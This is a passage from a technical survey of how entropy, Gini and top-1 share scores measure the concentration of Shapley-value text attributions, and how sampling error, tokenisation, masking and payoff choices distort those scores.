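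If we set negative attributions to zero, entropy also depends on whether the payoff is the log-odds of "positive" or "negative". These log-odds differ only in sign, so switching between them reverses the sign of every attribution. With the log-odds of "negative", zeroing leaves only "not", and entropy is 0. With absolute values, both payoffs give 0.94 bits.

| Score | Absolute values | Negatives set to zero, payoff "positive" | Negatives set to zero, payoff "negative" |
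|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | not | good | not |
| Top-1 share | 77% | 80% | 100% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Effective number of units | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Setting negative values to zero is reasonable when the goal is to find which words support the model's verdict and the payoff is the model's score for that verdict. The resulting concentration score then describes only the supporting attributions. An entropy value is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how it treated negative values.

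### When the scores disagree

Concentration scores can rank the same two attributions differently. For example, in one attribution for a five-word text, two words hold 50% each and the others hold nothing. In another, one word holds 60% and the other four hold 10% each. The second is more concentrated by top-1 share (60% against 50%), but the first is more concentrated by entropy (1 bit against 1.77 bits, or an effective number of 2 against 3.4) and by the Gini coefficient (0.6 against 0.4).

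Both rankings are valid because the scores measure different things. Top-1 share shows whether a single word dominates, while entropy also reflects how many other words contribute. A paper that reports only one score may draw a conclusion that the other would reverse.

Hurley and Rickard listed six conditions that a good sparsity measure should meet. Of the fifteen measures they tested, only the Gini coefficient met all six. Two formulas based on Shannon entropy failed every condition, but this result doesn't apply to attribution entropy because neither formula uses absolute shares.

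Attribution entropy meets four of the six conditions. Measured this way, concentration falls when credit moves from a larger unit to a smaller one without changing their order, and when every unit gains the same amount. It rises when one unit keeps gaining, and it stays the same when all the attributions are multiplied by a constant. Entropy fails the two conditions that involve the number of units. Under these, copying the whole list so that every score appears twice should leave concentration the same, and adding a unit with a score of zero should increase it.

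Whether these failures are defects depends on what the score is used for. If the three scores for "not very good" appeared twice in a six-word text, the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.48, but the effective number of units would double to 3.8. A reader would have twice as many important words to look at, and a measure of complexity should arguably reflect that.

### Longer inputs

Raw entropy tends to grow with the length of the text because its maximum for $n$ words is $\log n$. Ten words with equal shares of the attribution give 3.3 bits and a hundred give 6.6, although both attributions are as even as possible. Dividing by $\log n$ gives 1 in both cases, which is the main argument for normalising.

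The scores can move in different directions when attributions are less even, for example when one word has half of the credit and the other words split the rest equally.

| Score | 11 words | 101 words |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.66 | 4.32 |
| Effective number of units | 6.3 | 20 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The longer text's attribution is less concentrated than the shorter text's by raw entropy, more concentrated by normalised entropy and the Gini coefficient, and equally concentrated by top-1 share. A study that compares short and long prompts could report any of these three results from the same attributions, depending on which score it used.

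Normalising is most misleading when the extra text is irrelevant. If two words share the credit equally in a two-word input, normalised entropy is 1. Adding eight words that never affect the payoff lowers it to 0.30. The same two words still hold all the credit and the effective number is still 2, but the lower score makes the attribution look focused. In practice the extra words rarely score exactly zero, because sampling noise gives them small scores. Fixed template text in a prompt could have the same effect as the added words.

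Texts with the same normalised entropy can also differ in how many units a reader has to examine. The effective number of units is $n$, the number of units in the text, raised to the power of the normalised entropy. A value of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 4 effective units in a text of 16 and 100 in a text of 10,000.

The problem shows up in published figures. In *TriGuard*, Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025) measured the entropy of Integrated Gradients attributions for image classifiers. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. For their simplest network, entropy averaged 5.13 nats on MNIST (handwritten digits), 6.06 on FashionMNIST (clothing) and 7.40 on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). They suggest that CIFAR-10 scores highest because its images are more complex.

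However, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, while an MNIST or FashionMNIST image has only 784, so the maximum entropy is 8.03 nats for CIFAR-10 and 6.66 for the other two. Dividing each dataset's entropy by its maximum gives 0.77 for MNIST, 0.91 for FashionMNIST and 0.92 for CIFAR-10. This removes most of the difference between FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, but MNIST still scores lower. Part of the remaining difference may come from the images themselves. Chalasani and colleagues note that most of an MNIST image is black, and when the blank baseline image is also black, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero whatever the model does.

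Explanation methods are similarly hard to compare with each other, because they may score different numbers of units. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) point out that methods which remove parts of the input usually work on groups of features, and that these coarser explanations get lower complexity scores. Before comparing methods, Saifullah and colleagues therefore sum each method's attributions over the same words and image patches. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) and Sun instead compute entropy over only the top $k$ entries, with the same $k$ for every method. This makes the methods comparable on a given text, but $k$ varies between texts, so differences in entropy between texts may still partly reflect differences in $k$.

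### What the scores leave out

Every concentration score reduces the attribution to a single number and loses most of its information, including the signs of the values. If "not" had an attribution of +17/6 instead of −17/6, entropy would be the same, although the word would be evidence for the opposite verdict.

Losing the sign is a particular problem when researchers average attributions, for example to combine the scores for several output tokens. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two attributions, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two units. Averaging can also lower entropy, because scores with opposite signs cancel. The attributions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have maximum entropy, but their average, (1, 0), has an entropy of 0. So although Shapley values are additive across output tokens, the entropy of an averaged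 attribution can be higher or lower than that of every attribution in the average.

Converting scores to shares also removes their total size. If we divide every payoff in the "not very good" table by 1,000, the full phrase moves the probability of "positive" from 50% to only 49.95%, but the shares are still 17/22, 1/22 and 4/22, and the entropy is still 0.94 bits. An attribution can therefore look sharply focused when the text has almost no influence on the output. Reporting the total absolute attribution next to the entropy would reveal this. The difference between the full and empty payoffs is less suitable because large positive and negative scores can cancel out.

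The scores also don't depend on which units receive the credit. An attribution that gave 77% to "very" could have the same entropy as one that gave 77% to "not". Chalasani and colleagues describe a sparse attribution as one in which only the truly predictive features have significant scores, but the Gini coefficient doesn't measure whether the features with significant scores are the predictive ones.

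A correct explanation is sometimes spread across much of the input. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) tests explanations for satellite images, in which a class such as forest may fill much of the picture. In one example, an explanation based on covering parts of the image scored 0.08 for sparseness. An explanation from another method scored 0.47, but the paper describes it as compact and misleading. Summarizing a long document is probably similar, since many of the document's sentences should matter.

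Concentration captures little about how units combine. For example, a model's payoff might be 1 when two words are both present and 0 when neither is. The model could require both words for that payoff, accept either one, or add half a point for each. In all three cases, each word has a Shapley value of 1/2, so the entropy is 1 bit.

Repetition in the text may also cause high entropy. Ten mentions of one decisive symptom would share the credit equally, like the two redundant signs in Delaunay's triage note. The effective number of units would be 10, even though the model's rule would be very simple.

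### How researchers have interpreted low entropy

Many papers stay close to Bhatt and colleagues' original meaning. Sun repeats the argument that people can take in only a limited amount of information, and *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) calls its lower-entropy explanations "more focused and discriminative".

But an explanation may be short because of the method that produced it, since a method can change how concentrated the attributions are while the model stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues propose algorithms that search among mixtures of several explanations for one whose entropy is no higher than that of any of the originals. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) includes a setting that makes attributions more or less concentrated. Along the path from the blank image to the real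 one, its method keeps the weights nearly equal where the model's output barely changes, because strong gradients there are mostly noise, and lets them concentrate where the output changes quickly.

Concentration can also depend on the model. Chalasani and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained to resist small input changes designed to cause errors. This training raised the average Gini coefficient of DeepSHAP attributions by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on FashionMNIST, and lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 4.7%. A standard technique for shrinking a model's weights raised the coefficient by less than 0.01. Since the images and the attribution method were the same, the difference comes from what the networks had learned. It shows that the networks trained this way respond to fewer pixels, but not that they process those pixels more simply.

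He, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison within one model in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*. They trained a network to predict how risky passengers find a motorway situation and computed SHAP values for its inputs, such as speed and distance. The top-1 share rose with the level of risk, typically by about one percentage point per point on the rating scale. They appropriately call this only "mild focusing" and stress that the network never comes close to relying on a single cue.

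Other papers treat low entropy as evidence about reasoning. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025) study models that write code. They find small sets of tokens that are enough to preserve each prediction, pool these over many samples and sort them into categories such as loops and punctuation. Sorting cut the entropy by about half, which they present as evidence of "genuine, structured reasoning patterns". But grouping subtracts the average entropy within the groups from the original value, so it can never raise entropy, and even random groups would normally lower it. To support their interpretation, they would need to show that meaningful categories reduce entropy more than random groups of the same sizes.

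Mahato and colleagues are more tentative. They call a low-entropy attribution "potentially more interpretable" and describe the link to interpretable reasoning as a hypothesis. Their results give it little support. They trained some networks with a penalty on the entropy of the gradients, meant to make attributions sparser. For the simplest network on MNIST, the strongest penalty instead raised attribution entropy from 4.47 to 5.29 nats. It also made the attributions much more stable when the blank reference image changed, which they count as an improvement. For MobileNetV3 on the same images, the penalty lowered entropy from 5.80 to 4.21 nats.

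Across their models, Mahato and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 between entropy and attribution drift, their measure of instability. This means that more focused, lower-entropy attributions tended to drift more, although Mahato and colleagues take it to suggest that they are slightly more stable. With only about fifteen combinations of model and dataset, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance.

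## How does a small sampling budget distort concentration?

Sampling error in the attributions carries over into concentration scores. The scores use absolute values, so a word whose true attribution is zero gets a positive share whether its error is positive or negative. In a long text, these small shares can add up to more than the share of the word that matters.

### How much estimates change between runs

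Yang and colleagues measured the instability by changing only the random seed. They explained BERT's predictions on 500 texts each from Yelp and MNLI, using five different seeds per text, and compared the token rankings from each pair of runs. In the table, "shared top 5" is the average number of tokens that both runs ranked in their top five.

| Method | Rank correlation, Yelp | Shared top 5, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI | Shared top 5, MNLI |
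|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 calls | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 calls | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 calls | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 calls | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

With 25 calls, two runs on the same Yelp review had on average less than 0.5 tokens in common among their top five. Two random picks of five tokens from a 100-token review would have 0.25 in common on average. With 2,000 calls, about half of the top five still changed between runs. The last row counts random orders rather than calls, and its 25 orders take about 5,000 calls for a 200-token review. This method was also the slowest.

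Longer texts gave less stable rankings, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the model's output. The number of phrases grows quickly with length, so a fixed sample of coalitions misses more of them.

They also found that a low mean squared error between runs did not mean a stable ranking. On Yelp, KernelSHAP with 25 calls had the lowest squared error (0.00 to two decimals) and the least stable ranking. With 200 calls, the squared error was by far the highest, at 0.82, but the ranking was slightly more stable. Squared error depends on the size of the scores, so two runs whose scores are nearly all close to zero can have a very low error and still order the tokens completely differently.

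The jump at 200 calls probably comes from the regression. Twenty-five coalitions are too few to determine the scores of 100 tokens, so standard solvers return the smallest scores that fit. When there are about as many coalitions as tokens, the scores are barely determined, and small irregularities in the payoffs can produce very large positive and negative values.

These figures are for 2018-era classifiers and a version of KernelSHAP that draws coalitions independently. Pairing each coalition with its complement would probably have made the rankings more stable for the same number of model calls.

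### More recent stability research

Some researchers still use budgets in the unstable range. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) uses KernelSHAP with 100 evaluations per text to explain BERT and two similar models. Small budgets are less of a problem when there are few units. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores whole documents and allows ten calls per document, or evaluates every coalition if that takes fewer calls. This covers all coalitions for up to five documents and about a tenth of them for ten documents.

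Newer stability studies mostly use tabular data, but they help to clarify which parts of a ranking can be stable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several explanation methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. They treat each feature's score as a distribution and count how many top-ranked features have distributions that overlap little enough for their order to be reliable. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and two true scores differ by $\Delta$, their measure of separation is

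$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The measure is 0 when the true scores are equal, 0.55 when they differ by one standard deviation and 0.81 when they differ by two. Two words with equal true scores therefore never get a reliable order, whatever the budget. In a long text where most words barely matter, much of the ranking may be arbitrary for this reason.

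Other instability comes from differences between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order across 50 models trained on the same tabular data with different seeds. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared several types of model. Their full feature rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.98, largely because most of the 47 features barely mattered in any of the models. The overlap between their top-five sets, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set, averaged only 0.44. A larger sampling budget would not remove these differences, since each attribution may be accurate for its own model.

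### How errors raise entropy

Suppose that one token in a 100-token text has a true Shapley value of 1 and the other 99 have a value of 0. The exact top-1 share is 100%, and the effective number of units is 1. Now give every score an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. (Real SHAP errors must add up to zero, so they are not fully independent, but this matters little with 100 tokens.)

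The absolute value of a normal error has a folded normal distribution, as *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out for SHAP estimates. Its mean is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, each of the 99 irrelevant tokens gets an absolute score of about 0.04 on average. Their scores total about 3.95, almost four times the score of the token that matters.

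The expected total absolute attribution is $T = 1 + 99\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is 4.95 here. The top-1 share is then about $1/T$, or 20%. The entropy in nats is approximately

$$H \approx \ln T - \frac{T-1}{T}\,(\ln\sigma + 0.058),$$

where 0.058 comes from the average of $|z|\ln|z|$ for a standard normal variable $z$. This gives 3.94 nats, or 52 effective units. Since halving the error takes four times as many calls, entropy falls slowly as the budget grows.

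| Standard deviation of error | Budget relative to second row | Top-1 share | Effective number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 11% | 65 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 20% | 52 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 34% | 33 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 56% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | 93% | 1.8 |
| 0 (exact values) | – | 100% | 1 |

If the errors that Musco and Witter measured on the crime dataset were spread evenly over the 100 tokens, the effective number would be about 42 for plain KernelSHAP and 16 for Leverage SHAP. An estimate that is accurate by the usual measure can therefore still give a very misleading entropy.

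Errors can also lower entropy. If all 100 tokens have a true value of 0.01, the exact effective number is 100, but errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 make the scores uneven and reduce it to about 75. Normally distributed noise alone gives an effective number of about 75% of the number of units, so adding noise moves both very focused and very even attributions towards that level. In the focused and even examples, the true effective numbers are 1 and 100, but the estimates are 52 and 75.

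The upward distortion is smaller for short texts. With 20 tokens, one of which matters, an error of 0.05 gives an effective number of 6, compared with 52 for the longer text. Attributions could therefore appear more focused for short prompts than for long ones even if a single word decides the output in every case.

The assumption that all tokens have similar errors suits KernelSHAP better than permutation sampling. In permutation sampling, a token that never affects the payoff adds zero in every order, so its estimate is always zero. More generally, Mayer and Wüthrich prove that an order and its reverse together give exact scores to any group of units that interact at most in pairs within the group and not at all with units outside it. KernelSHAP lacks this property, even with paired coalitions.

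In their example with five units, one order and its reverse gave the exact scores for the two units that met these conditions. For one of the other three, the estimate was 1.48 instead of 0.60. The effective number fell from 4.5 to 4.0, so here the error made the attribution look slightly more focused.

This difference may explain why, in Yang and colleagues' Yelp results, permutation sampling had a higher rank correlation than KernelSHAP with 8,000 calls but fewer shared tokens in the top five. Permutation sampling would give more consistent scores to the many words that barely matter, and those words make up most of a full ranking.

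### Estimators that force low entropy

Some estimators limit the number of non-zero scores, which has the opposite effect. By default, KernelExplainer, the SHAP library's implementation of KernelSHAP, selects ten features and gives all others a score of zero. According to SHAP's documentation, this setting, `l1_reg="num_features(10)"`, has been the default since version 0.47.0 (March 2025, according to SHAP's *Release notes*).

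Selecting only ten tokens from a 100-token text limits the effective number to 10 and normalised entropy to 0.5, whatever the model does. The Gini coefficient is at least 0.9. For 1,000 tokens, the limit on normalised entropy falls to 0.33, so longer texts would seem to have more focused attributions. The selected tokens' scores still add up to the full difference in payoff, so they also include credit that belongs to the omitted tokens. If 100 tokens should each get 0.01, the ten selected ones would get about 0.1 each.

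The older default, `auto`, used AIC, a statistical criterion, to choose the number of features whenever the sample covered less than 20% of all coalitions. The default budget is $2n + 2{,}048$ calls, so this applied to any text with 14 or more units. The number of non-zero scores could then vary between texts. Two studies that use KernelExplainer's default settings may therefore report different entropies only because their library versions differ. Turning feature selection off, for example by setting `l1_reg` to zero, avoids this but brings back the noise in the small scores.

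When one token holds all the credit, selecting at most ten features brings the entropy closer to its true value. Selection also gives users a short explanation, and *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes limiting the number of features as a way to ensure interpretability. But the low entropy then comes from a setting, so it cannot be evidence about the model.

Users who call the library's general `Explainer` on text usually get PartitionSHAP instead, according to SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook. PartitionSHAP divides credit equally among the tokens in an unsplit span, which can raise entropy. If the one important token in the 100-token example is in an unsplit span of 16 tokens, the effective number is 16 and the top-1 share is 6%, even without any random error.

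### Comparing models at the same budget

KernelSHAP's error depends on how closely an additive model fits the payoffs, so two models given the same number of calls can have different errors. Suppose two models have the same exact attribution for a 100-token text, with all the credit on one token. The first model's payoffs stay close to the additive fit, while the second's change erratically when words are missing and deviate from the fit five times as much. If the first model's scores have an error of 0.01, the second's have an error of 0.05. In the table above, these errors correspond to effective numbers of 13 and 52, even though the exact value is 1 for both. The second model would need 25 times as many calls to reach the same accuracy as the first.

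The same problem can affect comparisons between correct and incorrect answers, or between a model before and after further training. A difference in entropy may arise only because one set of payoffs is harder to approximate. Multiplying all of a model's payoffs by a constant doesn't cause this problem, because the scores and their sampling errors change by the same factor.

### Detecting and reducing the distortion

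Repeating the estimate with different seeds shows how much the scores vary, but the entropy can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. In the worked case with an error of 0.05, the effective number would average 52 across runs, with a standard deviation of only about 3. Averaging the entropies of 25 runs would not remove this bias, but averaging each token's signed scores over those runs before computing entropy would reduce the error to 0.01 and the effective number to 13.

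Stopping rules based on the accuracy of individual scores may also stop sampling too early. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) recommends stopping when the largest standard deviation is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the worked case, the 1% rule would stop sampling at an error of about 0.01, when the effective number is still 13. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, uses a similar rule, adding coalitions until its estimated errors fall below a threshold.

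Plotting entropy against the budget is a more direct check. If entropy is still falling when the budget doubles, it partly reflects sampling error. The top-1 share can also be extrapolated roughly to its value without sampling noise. In the worked case, quadrupling the budget lowers the reciprocal of the share from 4.95 to 2.97. Because this halves the noise, the remaining excess is as large as the drop of 1.98, and subtracting it from 2.97 gives about 1, the correct value. The extrapolation works less well when many tokens have real but small scores, since positive and negative errors then partly cancel.

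With KernelSHAP, a researcher can also measure the noise by adding a few dummy units that correspond to no text. Including or removing them never changes the input, so the other units' exact Shapley values stay the same and the dummies' true scores are zero. Any non-zero score for a dummy is therefore error. If the dummies' absolute scores average 0.04 in a 100-token text, noise could account for about 4 units of the total absolute attribution. Feature selection must be off for this test. The test doesn't work with permutation sampling, which always gives such dummies a score of zero. With that method, a researcher can instead estimate the error from how much each token's contribution varies across orders.

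Removing the randomness makes results repeatable without necessarily making them accurate. Kelodjou and colleagues found that the features KernelSHAP selected varied across 20 runs on the same case, with an overlap of 0.74. They eliminated the variation by evaluating all coalitions of certain sizes, starting with those that contain or omit a single unit. For 15 units this takes 30 calls, or 240 if it also includes those that contain or omit two. For 100 tokens it takes 200 and 10,100, so most budgets would cover only the first group. Every run would then give the same scores, but those scores could all have the same error, because the method has tested no coalitions of intermediate size.

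When the model generates text, random variation in its answers adds more error. Naudot and colleagues point out that reusing a stored answer for each coalition can make the model seem less random than it is. A repeat run that uses the same stored answers would not reveal this variation either. Calling the model several times for each coalition and averaging the payoffs reduces the error, but the extra calls leave less of the budget for sampling new coalitions.

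## How do the choice of units, removal method and payoff change concentration?

Even when Shapley values are computed exactly from a complete payoff table, with no sampling error, a concentration score still depends on the units, the removal method and the payoff. Changing any of these can make the same model's attribution for the same text look more or less focused.

### Splitting and merging words

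Suppose a tokenizer splits "not" in "not very good" into two pieces that affect the classifier only when both are present. The −3 from "not" and "good" together is now split equally among three units. Two of them are pieces of "not", so the word gets two thirds of that effect instead of half. The total score for "not" goes from −2.83 to −3.5, although the classifier is the same.

The table shows this split alongside other ways of dividing the phrase.

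| Units | Scores | Top-1 share | Effective number of units | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not / very / good | −2.83, 0.17, 0.67 | 77% | 1.9 | 0.59 |
| "not" in two pieces | −1.75, −1.75, 0.25, 1.25 | 35% | 3.4 | 0.89 |
| "good" in two pieces | −2.25, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 90% | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| not / very good | −3, 1 | 75% | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| not very / good | −2.5, 0.5 | 83% | 1.6 | 0.65 |

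Splitting "not" spreads the attribution out, but splitting "good" makes it more focused, because the positive and negative effects involving "good" now almost cancel. So using more units can either raise or lower concentration. Two models with different tokenizers could get different token-level entropies even if they responded to whole words identically.

Merging words into one unit can also change their total score. "Very good" scores 1 as one unit, but the separate scores of its words add up to 0.83. Adding word scores together can therefore give explanations the same number of units, but the sums are not the Shapley values of the larger units.

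MExGen, the sentence-first method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, produces explanations with units of several sizes. It divides the highest-scoring sentences into words, or into phrases of up to ten words based on grammatical structure. In their question-answering tests, it divided only the top-scoring sentence.

MExGen divides the most important part of the text most finely. Suppose one of ten sentences has 60% of the credit, the other nine share the rest equally, and no effect depends on a combination of units. The effective number is 4.7. If MExGen divides the top sentence into 20 words that matter equally, each word has 3% of the credit, less than the 4.4% for each of the other sentences, and the effective number rises to 28. If a single word has all of the top sentence's credit, the effective number stays at 4.7. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide each unit's score by its number of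 tokens to rank units of different lengths when they test explanations. Concentration scores normally don't correct for length.

People may not strongly prefer one level of detail. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, of whom 56% preferred the mixed units and 44% preferred sentences, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead lets users choose the units. The interactive tool also plots how the output changes as units are removed or added in order of importance, so users can check the explanation. Study participants found its explanations more useful than those from PartitionSHAP and MExGen. This suggests that user-chosen units help people read explanations, but they also make concentration harder to interpret. If a user marks "not very good" as one unit, the top-1 share for that phrase is 100%,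 however the classifier uses the individual words.

### Restricting the coalitions

Some methods keep words as units but use only certain coalitions. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) selects coalitions from a dependency tree, a diagram of the grammatical dependencies between words in a sentence. The main word is at level 1, the words that depend on it are at level 2, and so on. An allowed coalition contains every word above a given level, any selection of words from that level, and none from below. A word's score is its average marginal contribution to the allowed coalitions at its own level and above.

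In "not very good", "good" is the main word, and we can treat the other two as depending on it. We then add "good" only to the empty coalition, which gives it a score of 2. We add "not" to the empty coalition, to "good" alone and to "very good", where it contributes −1, −4 and −5, so its score is their average, −3.33.

A weighted version divides each score by the word's level in the tree, on the grounds that words near the top are the foundation of the sentence. Naudot and colleagues instead restrict coalitions with a window that slides along the text. They calculate Shapley values for the units inside the window while keeping everything outside it, then average each unit's scores over all windows that contain it.

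| Method | not | very | good | Top word and share | Effective number of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −2.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | not, 77% | 1.9 |
| SyntaxShap | −3.33 | 0.33 | 2 | not, 59% | 2.3 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted | −1.67 | 0.17 | 2 | good, 52% | 2.3 |
| Sliding window of two words | −4.5 | 0.25 | −1 | not, 78% | 1.9 |

The two versions of SyntaxShap have nearly the same effective number but different top words. The difference comes entirely from the weights, which halve the score of "not" because of its place in the tree. The sliding window has almost the same concentration as the Shapley value but gives "good" the opposite sign.

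SyntaxShap gives up efficiency, and it guarantees equal scores for interchangeable words only if they are at the same level. Amara and colleagues argue that these losses need not make explanations worse. They tested this on next-word predictions by keeping the top-scoring half of the words and measuring how far the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next words fell. For Mistral 7B, one of the two SyntaxShap versions had the smallest drop on each of three datasets, and ordinary sampled Shapley values did worse than random scores. For the older GPT-2, replacing one word at a time did best on all three. The grammatical restriction may therefore work better for some models than others.

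### Deleting, masking and replacing

A replacement for a missing word can affect the output. Suppose each mask symbol in the example lowers the log-odds by 0.5 compared with deleting the word. Keeping a word avoids that penalty, so every score rises by 0.5. The share of "not" falls from 77% to 56%, and the effective number rises to 2.6. If each mask raises the log-odds by 0.5 instead, the share of "not" is 87% and the effective number is 1.6.

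Much smaller shifts matter in long texts. If one of 100 words contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, a shift of 0.02 per mask reduces the top-1 share from 100% to about a third and raises the effective number from 1 to about 40. This resembles the effect of sampling error, but extra model calls can't remove it, because these are the exact Shapley values for that removal method.

Natural-looking replacements can have larger effects. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examines a BERT classifier that labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. When "confusing" is replaced with "brief", the probability of "negative" is 0.03 with "plot" but 0.51 if "practice" replaces "plot" as well. In this comparison, "plot" appears to reduce the probability by 0.48. With "vague" as the replacement for "confusing" and "script" for "plot", the apparent reduction is only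 0.11. Both comparisons make "plot" look like evidence against the negative verdict, while Lu's reference ranking puts it second among the words that support it. (That ranking is itself the best-performing of several that researchers proposed, so it isn't a certain answer.)

Lu suggests replacing removed words with neutral ones, which leave the model's prediction at its average when they appear alone, and approximates this by weighting replacements according to the model's uncertainty. This should reduce shifts like the one in the mask example, but a word that is neutral alone may still have an effect in combination with others. Deleting words avoids having to choose a replacement but can leave ungrammatical text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had BERT fill the gaps with words that fit the sentence and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

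### The dispute over unrealistic inputs

Researchers disagree about whether removal should produce realistic inputs at all. One approach, usually called marginal or interventional, fills the gaps without regard to the units that remain. The other, called conditional or "on-manifold", fills them with values that are likely given those units. If $x_S$ is the part of the input that remains and $x'_{\bar S}$ the replacement for the rest, the two payoffs are

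$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr].$$

According to Sarpong and Commey, they agree only when the features are independent of one another, which words in a sentence clearly are not.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for the conditional version because a model's output on an input unlike its training data may be meaningless, and so may Shapley values that average over such outputs. They built an artificial dataset in which five of each outlier's 20 features broke the usual pattern. Marginal values failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two thirds when there was more. Conditional values had a far lower error rate.

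Frye and colleagues also trained a model to predict income from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions in 98.5% of cases, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. Conditional Shapley values were similar for both models, because other features still carried the information about sex.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat the same behaviour as a defect. Conditional values can credit a feature the model never uses, just because it is correlated with one the model does use. In their diabetes example, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the other seven also got non-zero scores. They propose replacing removed features with values from a single fixed baseline input, which guarantees that unused features score zero.

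Another of their results shows that the removal method can force equal attributions, whatever the model does. Suppose the conditional distribution comes from matching the remaining features against the training data, and each of the input's feature values appears nowhere else in that data. Keeping any one feature then identifies the whole input, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Averaged over all orderings, every feature gets an equal share, and entropy is at its maximum. Text would come close to this if gaps were filled only from matching documents, because even a few words in fixed positions often identify a document.

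Filling gaps with a language model has a milder effect. Suppose a model's payoff is 1 if a text contains "Francisco" and 0 otherwise. With deletion, "Francisco" gets all the credit in "San Francisco". If the language model restores "Francisco" half of the time when only "San" remains, "San" gets 25%, and the effective number rises from 1 to 1.75. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a stronger case in a linear model, where an unused feature scores as high as the correlated feature the model uses.

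Conditional values, which fill in removed words based on the words that remain, can also raise concentration. If "San" and "Francisco" each add half a point to the payoff, deletion gives them equal shares. If filling in always restores "San" when only "Francisco" remains, but restores "Francisco" half of the time when only "San" remains, "Francisco" gets 62.5% of the total.

The choice between marginal and conditional values depends on whether an attribution should show which inputs the model computes with or which information its predictions carry. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the application should decide. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives two examples. Marginal values suit a loan applicant who wants to know what would directly improve their chances,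 while conditional values suit a researcher studying gene expression in patients with blood cancer.

For claims about how a language model processes a prompt, marginal values or deletion seem the better choice, because conditional concentration partly measures how predictable the text is. Both are still open to the objection that they use unrealistic inputs. The field has not settled on one convention, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, so a paper that reports only "Shapley values" leaves the removal method unclear.

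### Log-odds, probabilities and answer similarity

Now suppose that two words add 4 and 1 to the log-odds of the model's answer, starting from 0. With log-odds as the payoff, the words have shares of 80% and 20%. Converting to probabilities gives 0.5 for neither word, 0.982 for the first alone, 0.731 for the second alone and 0.993 for both. The first word's Shapley value is then

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.982-0.5)+(0.993-0.731)\bigr]=0.372,$$

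and the second word's is 0.121.

| Payoff | First word | Second word | Effective number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 80% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Probability | 75% | 25% | 1.75 |
| Log probability | 71% | 29% | 1.82 |

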